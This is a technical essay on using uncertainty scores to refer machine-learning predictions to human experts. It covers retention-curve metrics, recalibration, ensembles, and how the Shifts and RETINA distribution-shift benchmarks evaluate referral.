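total variance = average predicted variance + variance of the members' means

The first part is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. If the noise is the same for every case, the aleatoric part is constant, so the total and epistemic scores give the same referral order. The choice between them matters only when some cases are noisier than others, as predictions of a ship's power consumption are in rough weather.

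In segmentation, a model outlines an object such as a tumour pixel by pixel, but referral needs one uncertainty score for the whole image. Adding up the uncertainty of the pixels is simple and estimates the number of wrong pixels. However, the Dice score, which Traub and colleagues mention as the usual measure of quality for this task, also depends on the size of the regions. One minus the Dice score is the number of wrong pixels divided by the combined size of the predicted and true regions.

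Suppose a tumour of 10,000 pixels has 500 edge pixels that each have a 50% chance of being wrong, and a tumour of 100 pixels has 60 such pixels. The expected numbers of wrong pixels are 250 and 30, so ranking by summed uncertainty would put the large tumour first for referral. But the expected Dice losses are about 1.3% and 15%, so the small tumour needs expert review far more. Dividing the summed uncertainty by the size of the predicted outline would correct the order here, but it would fail for a tumour that the model missed entirely, because there is no outline to divide by.

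### Recalibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on 80% of the cases it gives a confidence of 0.8. Many networks are overconfident, and recalibration adjusts their confidence after training. Calibration makes it easier to set a threshold or compare the chance of error with a cost, but it does not necessarily improve the order in which cases are referred.

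If the adjustment is a strictly increasing function of the confidence, the cases stay in the same order and the curve does not change. For example, squaring every confidence score changes the calibration but not any of the areas or the failure AUROC.

Histogram binning, by contrast, groups cases with similar confidences and gives them all the same value, which creates ties. In the ten-case example with errors at ranks 3 and 9, two bins of five cases lower the failure AUROC from 0.56 to 0.50. Five bins of two raise it to 0.63, because each error happened to rank just above a correct prediction in confidence and a tie counts as half. On a large test set with a useful score, wide bins generally lower the AUROC. Rabanser and Papernot cite 2024 tests by Le-Coz and colleagues in which binning consistently lowered AUROC, as did two methods that rescale the output for each class separately.

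Rabanser and Papernot are inconsistent about binning. They first list it among the adjustments that leave the curve unchanged, along with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function to the data, but later warn that binning destroys the order within each bin. The warning is right, and it also applies to isotonic regression, which ties all cases on the same step. They suggest adding tiny random amounts to the tied scores, which decides which case goes first but does not recover the lost order.

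### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the most common form of recalibration, divides all of a network's logits (the raw outputs for each class) by the same number T before turning them into probabilities. This doesn't change the chosen class. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, so the order of the cases by confidence doesn't change either.

With three or more classes the order can change. Rabanser and Papernot give an example of two cases:

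| Logits | Highest probability at T = 1 | Highest probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Without scaling, the second case goes to the expert first, but at T = 3 the first case does. At low temperatures, confidence depends mainly on the top class's lead over the runner-up, which is larger in the first case. At high temperatures, it depends on the top class's lead over the average of all classes, which is larger in the second.

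The order changes whenever the two confidences cross at any temperature between 1 and the chosen one. In the example they cross at about 1.7, so every higher temperature gives the swapped order. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that such swaps need finely tuned logits and affect a vanishingly small share of cases, but their reasoning does not support this because it requires the two confidences to be equal at the chosen temperature itself. How often swaps occur in practice has to be measured.

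Temperature scaling had little effect on AUGRC in the comparison by Traub and colleagues. Their temperature-scaled score must be the highest probability after scaling, although they describe it as the largest scaled logit. Dividing all logits by one number cannot change how cases rank by their largest logit, yet the score's results are far from those of the largest raw logit. AUGRC, times 1,000, was 48.2 with scaling and 48.0 without it on iWildCam, and 54.8 and 54.6 on CIFAR-100. On BREEDS, CAMELYON and SVHN, the two values were equal to the printed precision.

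The largest raw logit scored 60.3 on iWildCam and 9.28 on BREEDS, compared with 48.0 and 6.86 for the highest probability. Turning logits into probabilities therefore affects the ranking far more than changing the temperature does. Cattelan and Silva found that rescaling can help more when a network's confidence is very unreliable, but their best method rescaled each image's logits by a different amount.

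### Ensembles and learned scores

Averaging the predictions of several networks can change the referral order much more. Suppose one network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9 on case A and 0.8 on case B. A second network gives the same classes 0.5 and 0.8. The first network alone would refer B first, but the averages are 0.7 and 0.8, so the ensemble would refer A first. The second network adds information about the cases that no adjustment of the first network's confidence could supply.

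Rabanser and Papernot compared four approaches on CIFAR-100 with three network designs: the unadjusted highest class probability, temperature scaling, an ensemble of five networks, and self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of doubtful examples during training. They measured E-AURC and the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left E-AURC largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training improved both slightly, and the ensembles reduced E-AURC the most. Tests on CIFAR-10 and a set of car photographs led to similar conclusions.

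The result for temperature scaling is convincing because the method changes only the confidence and keeps the predictions fixed. The result for ensembles is harder to interpret because an ensemble also makes different predictions, usually more accurate ones, and this alone can change E-AURC. Only a comparison on fixed predictions would isolate the effect of the ranking.

A second experiment tests the ranking more directly. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features, using a fifth of the training images, which they had held out from the classifier. They recorded how far this error predictor outperformed the classifier's own confidence during training. On CIFAR-100, its advantage grew for the plain and temperature-scaled networks but stayed near zero for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. On the car photographs, its advantage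 was small only for the ensemble.

This suggests that an ordinary network's features contain information about its errors that its confidence does not reflect. But the comparison uses squared error, so the predictor can score better by being better calibrated, even if it ranks the cases in the same order as confidence does. The published curves also show only the change since the first round of training, so a predictor with a large but constant advantage would appear to have none.

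If the features do contain such information, a score learned from them should beat the highest probability. In the results of Traub and colleagues, it did so only sometimes. ConfidNet did better than the highest probability on CAMELYON, with an AUGRC (times 1,000) of 4.36 against 8.13, but worse on iWildCam (82.0 against 48.0) and CIFAR-100 (57.5 against 54.6). One likely reason is that a network makes few errors on its own training data, so a score trained on the same data has few examples of failure to learn from.

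Averaging over dropout runs was a safer choice. It lowered the AUGRC of the highest probability from 48.0 to 42.8 on iWildCam, from 8.13 to 5.64 on CAMELYON and from 54.6 to 53.1 on CIFAR-100, and raised it only on BREEDS, from 6.86 to 6.89. These figures include any gain in accuracy from the averaging. No score in the comparison beat the plain highest probability in every test. A service should therefore try several scores on its own labelled cases and report the final error rate on separate cases, since the best of 13 scores on one test set may be ahead partly by chance.

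## Retention curves in benchmarks of distribution shift

Most of the comparisons so far used test cases that resemble the training data. In use, a model may also have to process scans from a new hospital, streets in a new city or weather in a new season. Such distribution shift usually raises the error rate. It can also make the uncertainty score less reliable, so referral works less well when there are more errors to catch. Benchmarks of distribution shift adopted retention curves to test for both problems at once.

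### Robustness and uncertainty in one test

According to *Shifts*, researchers had usually tested robustness and uncertainty separately. They judged robustness by how much a model's error rose on shifted data, and uncertainty by how well the uncertainty score detected shifted cases, measured by AUROC. This shift-detection AUROC differs from the failure AUROC, which measures how well the score detects errors.

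A referral score should be judged by how well it finds errors, not how well it detects shift, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar case and wrong about a rare case of a familiar kind. *Shifts* shows the difference with an ensemble that predicts the type of precipitation. Mutual information detected shift better than the highest class probability did, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.66, but the highest class probability was better at finding errors.

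Even a perfect shift detector would have been a poor referral score here. The ensemble was right on 68.2% of unshifted cases and 46.7% of shifted ones. A score based only on whether a case was shifted would have a failure AUROC of 0.61. Using the ensemble's highest predicted probability as the score gives about 0.70, which follows from the ensemble's accuracy and the area under its retention curve.

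*Shifts* therefore pools shifted and unshifted cases and draws one error-retention curve for the whole set. The area under the curve, which the paper calls R-AUC, depends on both the size of the errors and how well the uncertainty scores rank them. When each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, this area is the AUGRC. The models receive no labels showing which cases are shifted, because a deployed system would not have them either.

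### The tasks

*Shifts* has three tasks, and Malinin and colleagues added two more in the 2022 extension.

| Task | Training data | Shifted test data | Shifted share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather: temperature and precipitation | Tropical, dry and mild climates, September to early April | Snowy and polar climates, mid-May to early July | 51% |
| Translation from English to Russian | Mostly news and parliamentary text | Comments from Reddit | 51% |
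| Paths of nearby vehicles over five seconds | Moscow in dry weather | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, in all weather | 27% |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans | Scans from four places in France and the Netherlands | Scans from Lausanne | Reported separately |
| Power used by a cargo ship | Winds below 19 knots | Stronger winds in the most recent records | 50% |

The designers of a benchmark choose its share of shifted cases, and this share affects the retention curve. Assigning higher uncertainty to shifted cases improves the curve a good deal when half the cases are shifted, but would improve it much less in a service where one case in twenty is shifted.

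Shift is also not the only cause of the higher error on the shifted set. In a side experiment, *Shifts* added the missing climates and months to the weather models' training data. These are the results for the ensembles.

| Training data | Temperature error, unshifted | Temperature error, shifted | Precipitation accuracy, unshifted | Precipitation accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.11° | 1.75° | 68.2% | 46.7% |
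| With the other climates | 1.12° | 1.69° | 67.1% | 50.4% |
| With the other months | 1.12° | 1.60° | 67.6% | 50.2% |
| With both | 1.14° | 1.53° | 66.7% | 53.0% |

With both additions, the gap in temperature error shrinks from 0.64 to 0.39 degrees. The paper labels this last condition "no shift". If that is accurate, about three fifths of the original gap comes from weather that is harder to forecast. That share may be an overestimate, because the added data could still lack cold climates in summer, the combination in the test set.

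### How much of the area is base error

*Shifts* and its successor plot random and optimal baselines, but their tables give only the areas under the systems' own curves. The area for the random baseline is half the base error, so the next table uses it to show how much each system gains from its ranking. The base error is measured in squared degrees for temperature, as the error rate for precipitation, as 100 minus a quality score for translation, as a likelihood-based error for vehicle paths, and in units of 100,000 squared kilowatts for the ship.

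| System, whole test set | Base error | Random area | Reported area | Reduction from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, single model | 4.67 | 2.33 | 2.32 | 1% |
| Temperature, ensemble | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 33% |
| Precipitation, single model | 0.445 | 0.223 | 0.180 | 19% |
| Precipitation, ensemble | 0.427 | 0.214 | 0.164 | 23% |
| Translation, single model | 73.2 | 36.6 | 34.8 | 5% |
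| Translation, ensemble | 72.8 | 36.4 | 34.6 | 5% |
| Vehicle paths, behavioural cloning ensemble | 65.2 | 32.6 | 10.6 | 68% |
| Vehicle paths, deep imitative ensemble | 56.7 | 28.4 | 15.2 | 47% |
| Ship power, variational ensemble | 25.7 | 12.8 | 9.1 | 29% |
| Ship power, physics-based ensemble | 37.1 | 18.5 | 13.6 | 27% |

The ensemble has a smaller area than the single model in each of the first three pairs, but the reasons differ between pairs. For temperature, the single model predicts a variance for each forecast, and using that variance to choose which forecasts to refer is hardly better than choosing at random. The ensemble adds the disagreement among its members to the score. Its lower base error accounts for only a quarter to a third of the improvement in area, depending on the order of the steps, and its better ranking accounts for the rest.

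For translation, about nine tenths of the ensemble's small advantage comes from its lower base error. Ranking could make little difference because most translations had errors of similar size.

Each precipitation prediction is either right or wrong, so the optimal area is half the square of the base error, which is 0.099 for the single model and 0.091 for the ensemble. The PRR is 0.34 for the single model and 0.40 for the ensemble. Slightly more than half of the difference in area comes from the ensemble's higher accuracy. Some of the rest may come from the choice of score, since the paper used entropy for the single model and the highest probability for the ensemble.

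Between the two vehicle systems, the difference in ranking outweighs the difference in base error. Behavioural cloning trains a network to imitate recorded driving, and the deep imitative model is a more flexible network trained to do the same. The deep imitative ensemble has the lower base error but the larger area under the retention curve, because its score ranks the errors less well. *Shifts* gives the same explanation.

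The comparison also depends on the error measure. If error is the distance in metres between predicted and true paths, weighted by the model's confidence in each path, behavioural cloning still has the smaller area, but it also has the lower base error, at 1.08 against 1.49. That lower base error accounts for about two thirds to three quarters of its lead in area.

### Does the ranking survive the shift?

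The area under a retention curve for pooled data cannot show whether the uncertainty score works equally well on shifted and unshifted cases. For vehicle paths and ship power, the benchmarks also report results for each group separately, and the score can be compared with random referral in the same way within each group.

| System | Reduction from random, unshifted | Reduction from random, shifted |
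|---|---|---|
| Vehicle paths, behavioural cloning ensemble | 68% | 65% |
| Vehicle paths, deep imitative ensemble | 48% | 42% |
| Ship power, variational ensemble | 46% | 22% |
| Ship power, single physics-based model | 31% | about 1% |

The vehicle uncertainty scores rank errors almost as well in the new cities as in Moscow, so the areas under their retention curves grow mainly because the errors are larger. For the ship, the ranking gets much worse. In strong winds, an operator who referred cases using the physics-based model's uncertainty would do no better than one who referred cases at random.

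The score may be only partly responsible for the poorer ranking. If strong winds make power use less predictable from the available measurements, no score could rank the errors as well as before. Separating the two causes would require repeated measurements under the same conditions, or a simulation in which the noise is known.

Malinin and colleagues built such a simulation for a related purpose, using a physics model of the ship to generate 2.5 million records that combine speeds, winds and waves at random, including combinations a real captain would avoid. On these records, the ensemble of ordinary networks had a larger typical error than the physics-based ensemble (1,427 kilowatts against 1,204) but a slightly smaller area (4.20 against 4.41). They conclude that the ordinary networks can reach better operating points once a service uses the networks' uncertainty to detect errors.

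That is true at some referral rates, but perhaps not at useful ones. *Shifts* sets a working limit of 5% of cases for referral on all its tasks. At that rate, the two ship ensembles scored almost the same, 0.595 and 0.596, on the benchmark's measure of how well the retained predictions meet an error limit. The networks' smaller area must therefore depend largely on referral rates above 5%.

Rabanser and Papernot studied how shift contributes to the gap to the oracle on CIFAR-10C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 photographs, and on Camelyon17, which contains images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals. They conclude that addressing shift requires training methods that keep a model robust to it. The gap also depends on the base error, which shift usually raises, so a wider gap does not necessarily mean worse ranking.

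### Referring parts of a scan

In the lesion task, the unit of referral is a voxel (a cube of tissue one millimetre wide) instead of a patient. The model labels each voxel as lesion or healthy tissue and gives it an uncertainty. The retention curve shows how the quality of a scan's lesion map improves as an expert corrects the most uncertain voxels.

Malinin and colleagues measure quality with a normalised Dice score. Because the ordinary Dice score depends on lesion size, the normalised version rescales each patient's false alarms as if lesions made up 0.1% of every brain. The error is one minus this score. The results below are for the Lausanne scans, in percent.

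| System | Base error | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained with dropout, single run | 45.6 | 9.7 |
| The same network, five runs with dropout left on | 49.9 | 7.9 |
| Ensemble of five convolutional networks without dropout | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Ensemble of networks with a transformer component | 40.5 | 2.9 |

Leaving dropout on made the lesion maps worse but lowered the area under the retention curve. Malinin and colleagues take this as evidence that epistemic uncertainty is useful. However, the comparison changes both the prediction and the uncertainty score. The single run used the entropy of its own prediction, while the repeated runs were averaged and scored by reverse mutual information, a measure of how far the runs disagree. The comparison did not include the entropy of the averaged prediction, so it is unclear whether the averaging or the epistemic score helped. On scans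 from the training hospitals, the difference was also small (2.5 against 2.7) and well within the variation between trained networks.

The transformer ensemble's lead is clearer. Its base error is only 5% lower than the convolutional ensemble's, but its area under the retention curve is 61% lower, so nearly all of the improvement comes from better ranking of inputs by uncertainty.

These areas are small mainly because of what brain scans contain, and the models have little to do with it. Most of a scan is tissue that every model confidently and correctly labels as healthy. Errors are confined to a tiny share of voxels, and nearly any sensible score ranks them above the background. A curve that fell in a straight line from 40.5% to zero over the first 14% of voxels would have an area of about 2.9%. No doctor would relabel 14% of the voxels in a brain, so only a narrow strip at the curve's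 right-hand edge is useful.

### The F1-retention curve

*Shifts* gives two reasons for adding another curve. When most errors have similar sizes, as in translation, the error-retention curve depends more on the model than on its uncertainty score. In regression, noise in the measured values dominates the curve at low retention, after the expert has corrected the large systematic errors.

The remedy is to stop measuring the size of an error and ask only whether the prediction is acceptable. An evaluator draws the F1-retention curve as follows:

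1. Choose an error limit. For temperature it is one degree, which few people would notice. For ship power it is 500 kilowatts, and for vehicle paths it corresponds to a deviation of about one metre.
2. Mark each prediction as acceptable if its error is within the limit.
3. Sort the cases by uncertainty and keep a fraction c of them, the least uncertain.
4. Compute precision, the share of kept predictions that are acceptable, and recall, the share of acceptable predictions that are kept.
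5. Combine them as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and plot the result against c.
6. Repeat for every retention fraction and take the area, which the paper calls F1-AUC. Higher is better.

The printed formula for precision divides by one case too few, which matters only when very few cases remain.

The earlier ten-case example, with errors at ranks 3 and 9, has eight acceptable predictions.

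| Cases kept | Acceptable cases kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

F1 averages 0.62 over all ten retention fractions. Unlike an accuracy-rejection curve, this curve must fall towards zero at the left, because retaining few cases means referring most of the acceptable ones, and each of those unnecessary referrals counts as a mistake.

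### Why a better model can have a smaller F1 area

Traub and colleagues object that F1-AUC works only when each prediction is scored as either right or wrong. They also object that the score falls as accuracy rises above about 56%, which breaks their requirement that a metric improve when the classifier improves and the ranking stays the same.

The second objection follows from a short calculation. Let a be the share of all predictions that are acceptable, and let t be the share of all cases that are both acceptable and kept. Precision is t/c and recall is t/a, so

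F1 = 2t / (a + c)

With the optimal order, the kept cases are all acceptable until c reaches a, so t = c. Beyond that point every acceptable case is already in the retained set, so t = a. The area is the sum of two integrals:

- from c = 0 to a, the integral of 2c/(a + c), which is 2a(1 − ln 2)
- from c = a to 1, the integral of 2a/(a + c), which is 2a ln((1 + a)/(2a))

Adding them gives

optimal F1-AUC = 2a × (1 − ln 4 + ln(1 + 1/a))

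With predictions in the best order, the area under the F1-retention curve peaks at about 0.715, when the fraction of acceptable predictions is a = 0.56. It falls to 0.614 when every prediction is acceptable. In a set of ten cases, for example, a model with six acceptable predictions in the best order has an average F1 of 0.75, while a model with all ten acceptable has 0.66.

The fall is steep only when the ranking is very good. If the order is random, t = ac and the area is 2a × (1 − a ln(1 + 1/a)), which rises with a. The middle column of the next table is for a score that ranks half of the unacceptable predictions last and scatters the other half randomly among the acceptable ones, which gives a failure AUROC of 0.75.

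| Acceptable predictions | Optimal order | Failure AUROC of 0.75 | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.693 | 0.531 | 0.399 |
| 56% | 0.715 | 0.589 | 0.477 |
| 70% | 0.701 | 0.613 | 0.530 |
| 85% | 0.665 | 0.620 | 0.576 |
| 100% | 0.614 | 0.614 | 0.614 |

For the middling score, the maximum moves to about 85%, and the area then drops by less than 0.01. The 56% in the objection is therefore the worst case, which occurs with a perfect score. The metric still doesn't work for choosing between good models. When 85% of predictions are acceptable, random and optimal rankings differ in area by only 0.09, and a model whose predictions are all acceptable gets a smaller area than one with some unacceptable predictions and a good ranking.

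The results in *Shifts* show this fault. On vehicle paths, the behavioural cloning ensemble's average error rose from 57.8 on unshifted data to 95.0 on shifted data, and its error-retention area grew from 9.2 to 16.9. Yet its F1-AUC rose from 65.0% to 65.6%. About 80% of its predictions were acceptable, with somewhat fewer on the shifted data. In this range, losing acceptable predictions can raise the F1-AUC.

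The weather models are on the safe side of the maximum, where the metric gives a useful check. The single temperature model had an F1 of 0.619 at 95% retention. If its forecasts were ordered randomly, that score implies that 46% of them were acceptable and that the F1-AUC should be 0.431. The reported value is 0.434. Two different curves therefore indicate that this model's variance hardly ranks its errors. A few very large errors cannot explain this result, because F1 does not depend on how large those errors are.

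A simpler fix would have been to keep the error limit but plot the share of all cases that are both retained and unacceptable. This is the ordinary retention curve with unacceptable predictions counted as errors, so the area under it is an AUGRC. Like the F1 curve, it ignores noise below the limit, and it always improves when an unacceptable prediction becomes acceptable and the order of cases stays the same.

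The benchmark also reports F1 at 95% retention, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A model whose predictions are all acceptable scores 0.974, because it must refer 5% of them unnecessarily, whereas a model with 5% unacceptable predictions scores 1 if it ranks those as the most uncertain.

### Diabetic eye disease and the falling AUC

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* presents RETINA, a benchmark built around referral to an eye specialist, with total uncertainty as the referral score. Models learn to detect sight-threatening disease from 35,126 retina photographs in the EyePACS collection. The "country shift" test uses 2,929 photographs from APTOS, a collection from India that was taken with different equipment and has noisier images.

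The benchmark plots accuracy and the AUC of the diagnosis on the retained images. This AUC is the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher disease score than a random healthy one. The table compares an ordinary network with mean-field variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for each weight and averages predictions over weights drawn from the resulting distributions. The rows for wrong answers follow from the accuracies.

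| APTOS images | None referred | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, AUC | 92.2% | 80.1% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary network, accuracy | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Wrong machine answers per 100 images | 13.8 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| The same under random referral | 13.8 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Variational network, accuracy | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Wrong machine answers per 100 images | 15.9 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
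| The same under random referral | 15.9 | 8.0 | 4.8 |

The ordinary network is more accurate before referral, but the variational network makes about half as many errors on the remaining images when 70% are referred to the specialist. A benchmark that ranked the networks only by accuracy at full coverage would have put the wrong one first for this service.

The ordinary network's AUC falls to 55.4% while its accuracy hardly changes. Random referral would leave the AUC near 92.2% on average, so the fall, taken at face value, would mean that the network's uncertainty score is far worse than random. The 50% AUC of a coin toss is the baseline for random predictions, not for random referral.

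The accuracy figures support a milder conclusion, that the ordinary network's score is roughly as good as random referral when 50% or 70% of images are referred. The network makes slightly fewer errors than random referral at 50% and slightly more at 70%. Only 879 images remain at 70%, so the accuracy there has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, and the difference from random is well within chance. The score may do better at lower referral rates.

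AUC can fall this way because referral changes which images remain. With two classes, the least uncertain images are those with a disease score near 0 or near 1. If most of them are near 0, the retained set consists almost entirely of images that the network calls healthy. Suppose a network sorts 1,000 images into three groups:

| Group | Healthy | Diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Called diseased | 40 | 310 |
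| Called healthy with less confidence | 295 | 55 |
| Called healthy with great confidence | 255 | 45 |

The network classifies 86% of the images correctly. If all images within a group have the same score, its AUC is 0.85. A service that refers the first two groups keeps 300 images, and the network classifies 85% of them correctly. The AUC on these images is only 0.50, because they all have the same score. Referral has removed the easy comparisons, between images classified as diseased and images classified as healthy, and left only images that the network cannot rank against each other.

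The drop in AUC is still worth investigating. In the example, the network misses every diseased image it keeps, which the 85% accuracy does not show. Referring the same number of images at random would leave 42 wrong answers, 30 of them missed diseases, while the network leaves 45, all of them missed diseases. Counting missed diseases and false alarms separately, per 100 patients received, would show this directly. The AUC is a poor substitute because it can also fall for harmless reasons. If the retained set had 299 healthy images and one diseased image, the AUC would depend entirely on where that one image ranked.

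RETINA's other test, the "severity shift" task, shows the limit of the measure. The models train on eyes with at most moderate disease, and the shifted test set contains 3,524 images of severe disease. It has no healthy images, so the AUC is undefined on this set alone, and accuracy is the share of severe cases the model catches.

### Old thresholds on new data

A service has to set its referral threshold in advance, usually on data like the training set. When the data change, the uncertainty scores change too, and the service can refer a very different share of cases at the same threshold. A retention curve drawn on the new data does not show this, because the evaluator ranks those cases from scratch.

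The shift-detection AUROC is a good guide to this problem, even though it doesn't reliably show how well the scores find errors. It measures how far the scores on new data lie above those on old data. If the scores in both sets follow bell curves of equal width, and a service sets its threshold to refer 20% of the old cases, the AUROCs that *Shifts* reports would imply the following referral rates.

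| Score | Shift-detection AUROC | Referral rate on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle paths, behavioural cloning ensemble | 0.52 | 22% |
| Precipitation, highest probability | 0.66 | 40% |
| Translation, ensemble | 0.80 | 64% |
| Precipitation, mutual information | 0.83 | 70% |

Real scores will not follow bell curves exactly, so these rates are only rough. The differences are large enough to matter anyway. A team with time for 200 of 1,000 precipitation forecasts would receive about 400 with one score and 700 with the other, although both come from the same ensemble. (The same paper also gives shift-detection AUROCs near 0.31 for the highest probability of some transformer models. The entropy of the same predictions scores about 0.70, so the sign of the score is probably reversed there.)

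The vehicle system has the opposite problem. Its average error is 65% higher in the new cities, but an old threshold would refer hardly any more cases to a person, so someone monitoring only the number of referrals would not notice the increase in error.

If a service set its threshold by weighing the harm of errors against the burden of referrals, and the score reliably estimates the probability of error, the threshold should stay the same and harder data should produce more referrals. If staff time limits the number of referrals, the service can reset the threshold on recent cases without labels, which restores the referral rate but not the error rate.

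A benchmark can test for this with little extra work. *Shifts* already has separate development and evaluation sets, each with its own shifted part. An evaluator could fix the threshold on the unshifted development data, apply it unchanged to the shifted evaluation data, and mark the resulting point on the retention curve. The distance along the curve between that point and the intended 20% would show how much the workload changed, and the height of the curve at that point would show how many errors the service let through.
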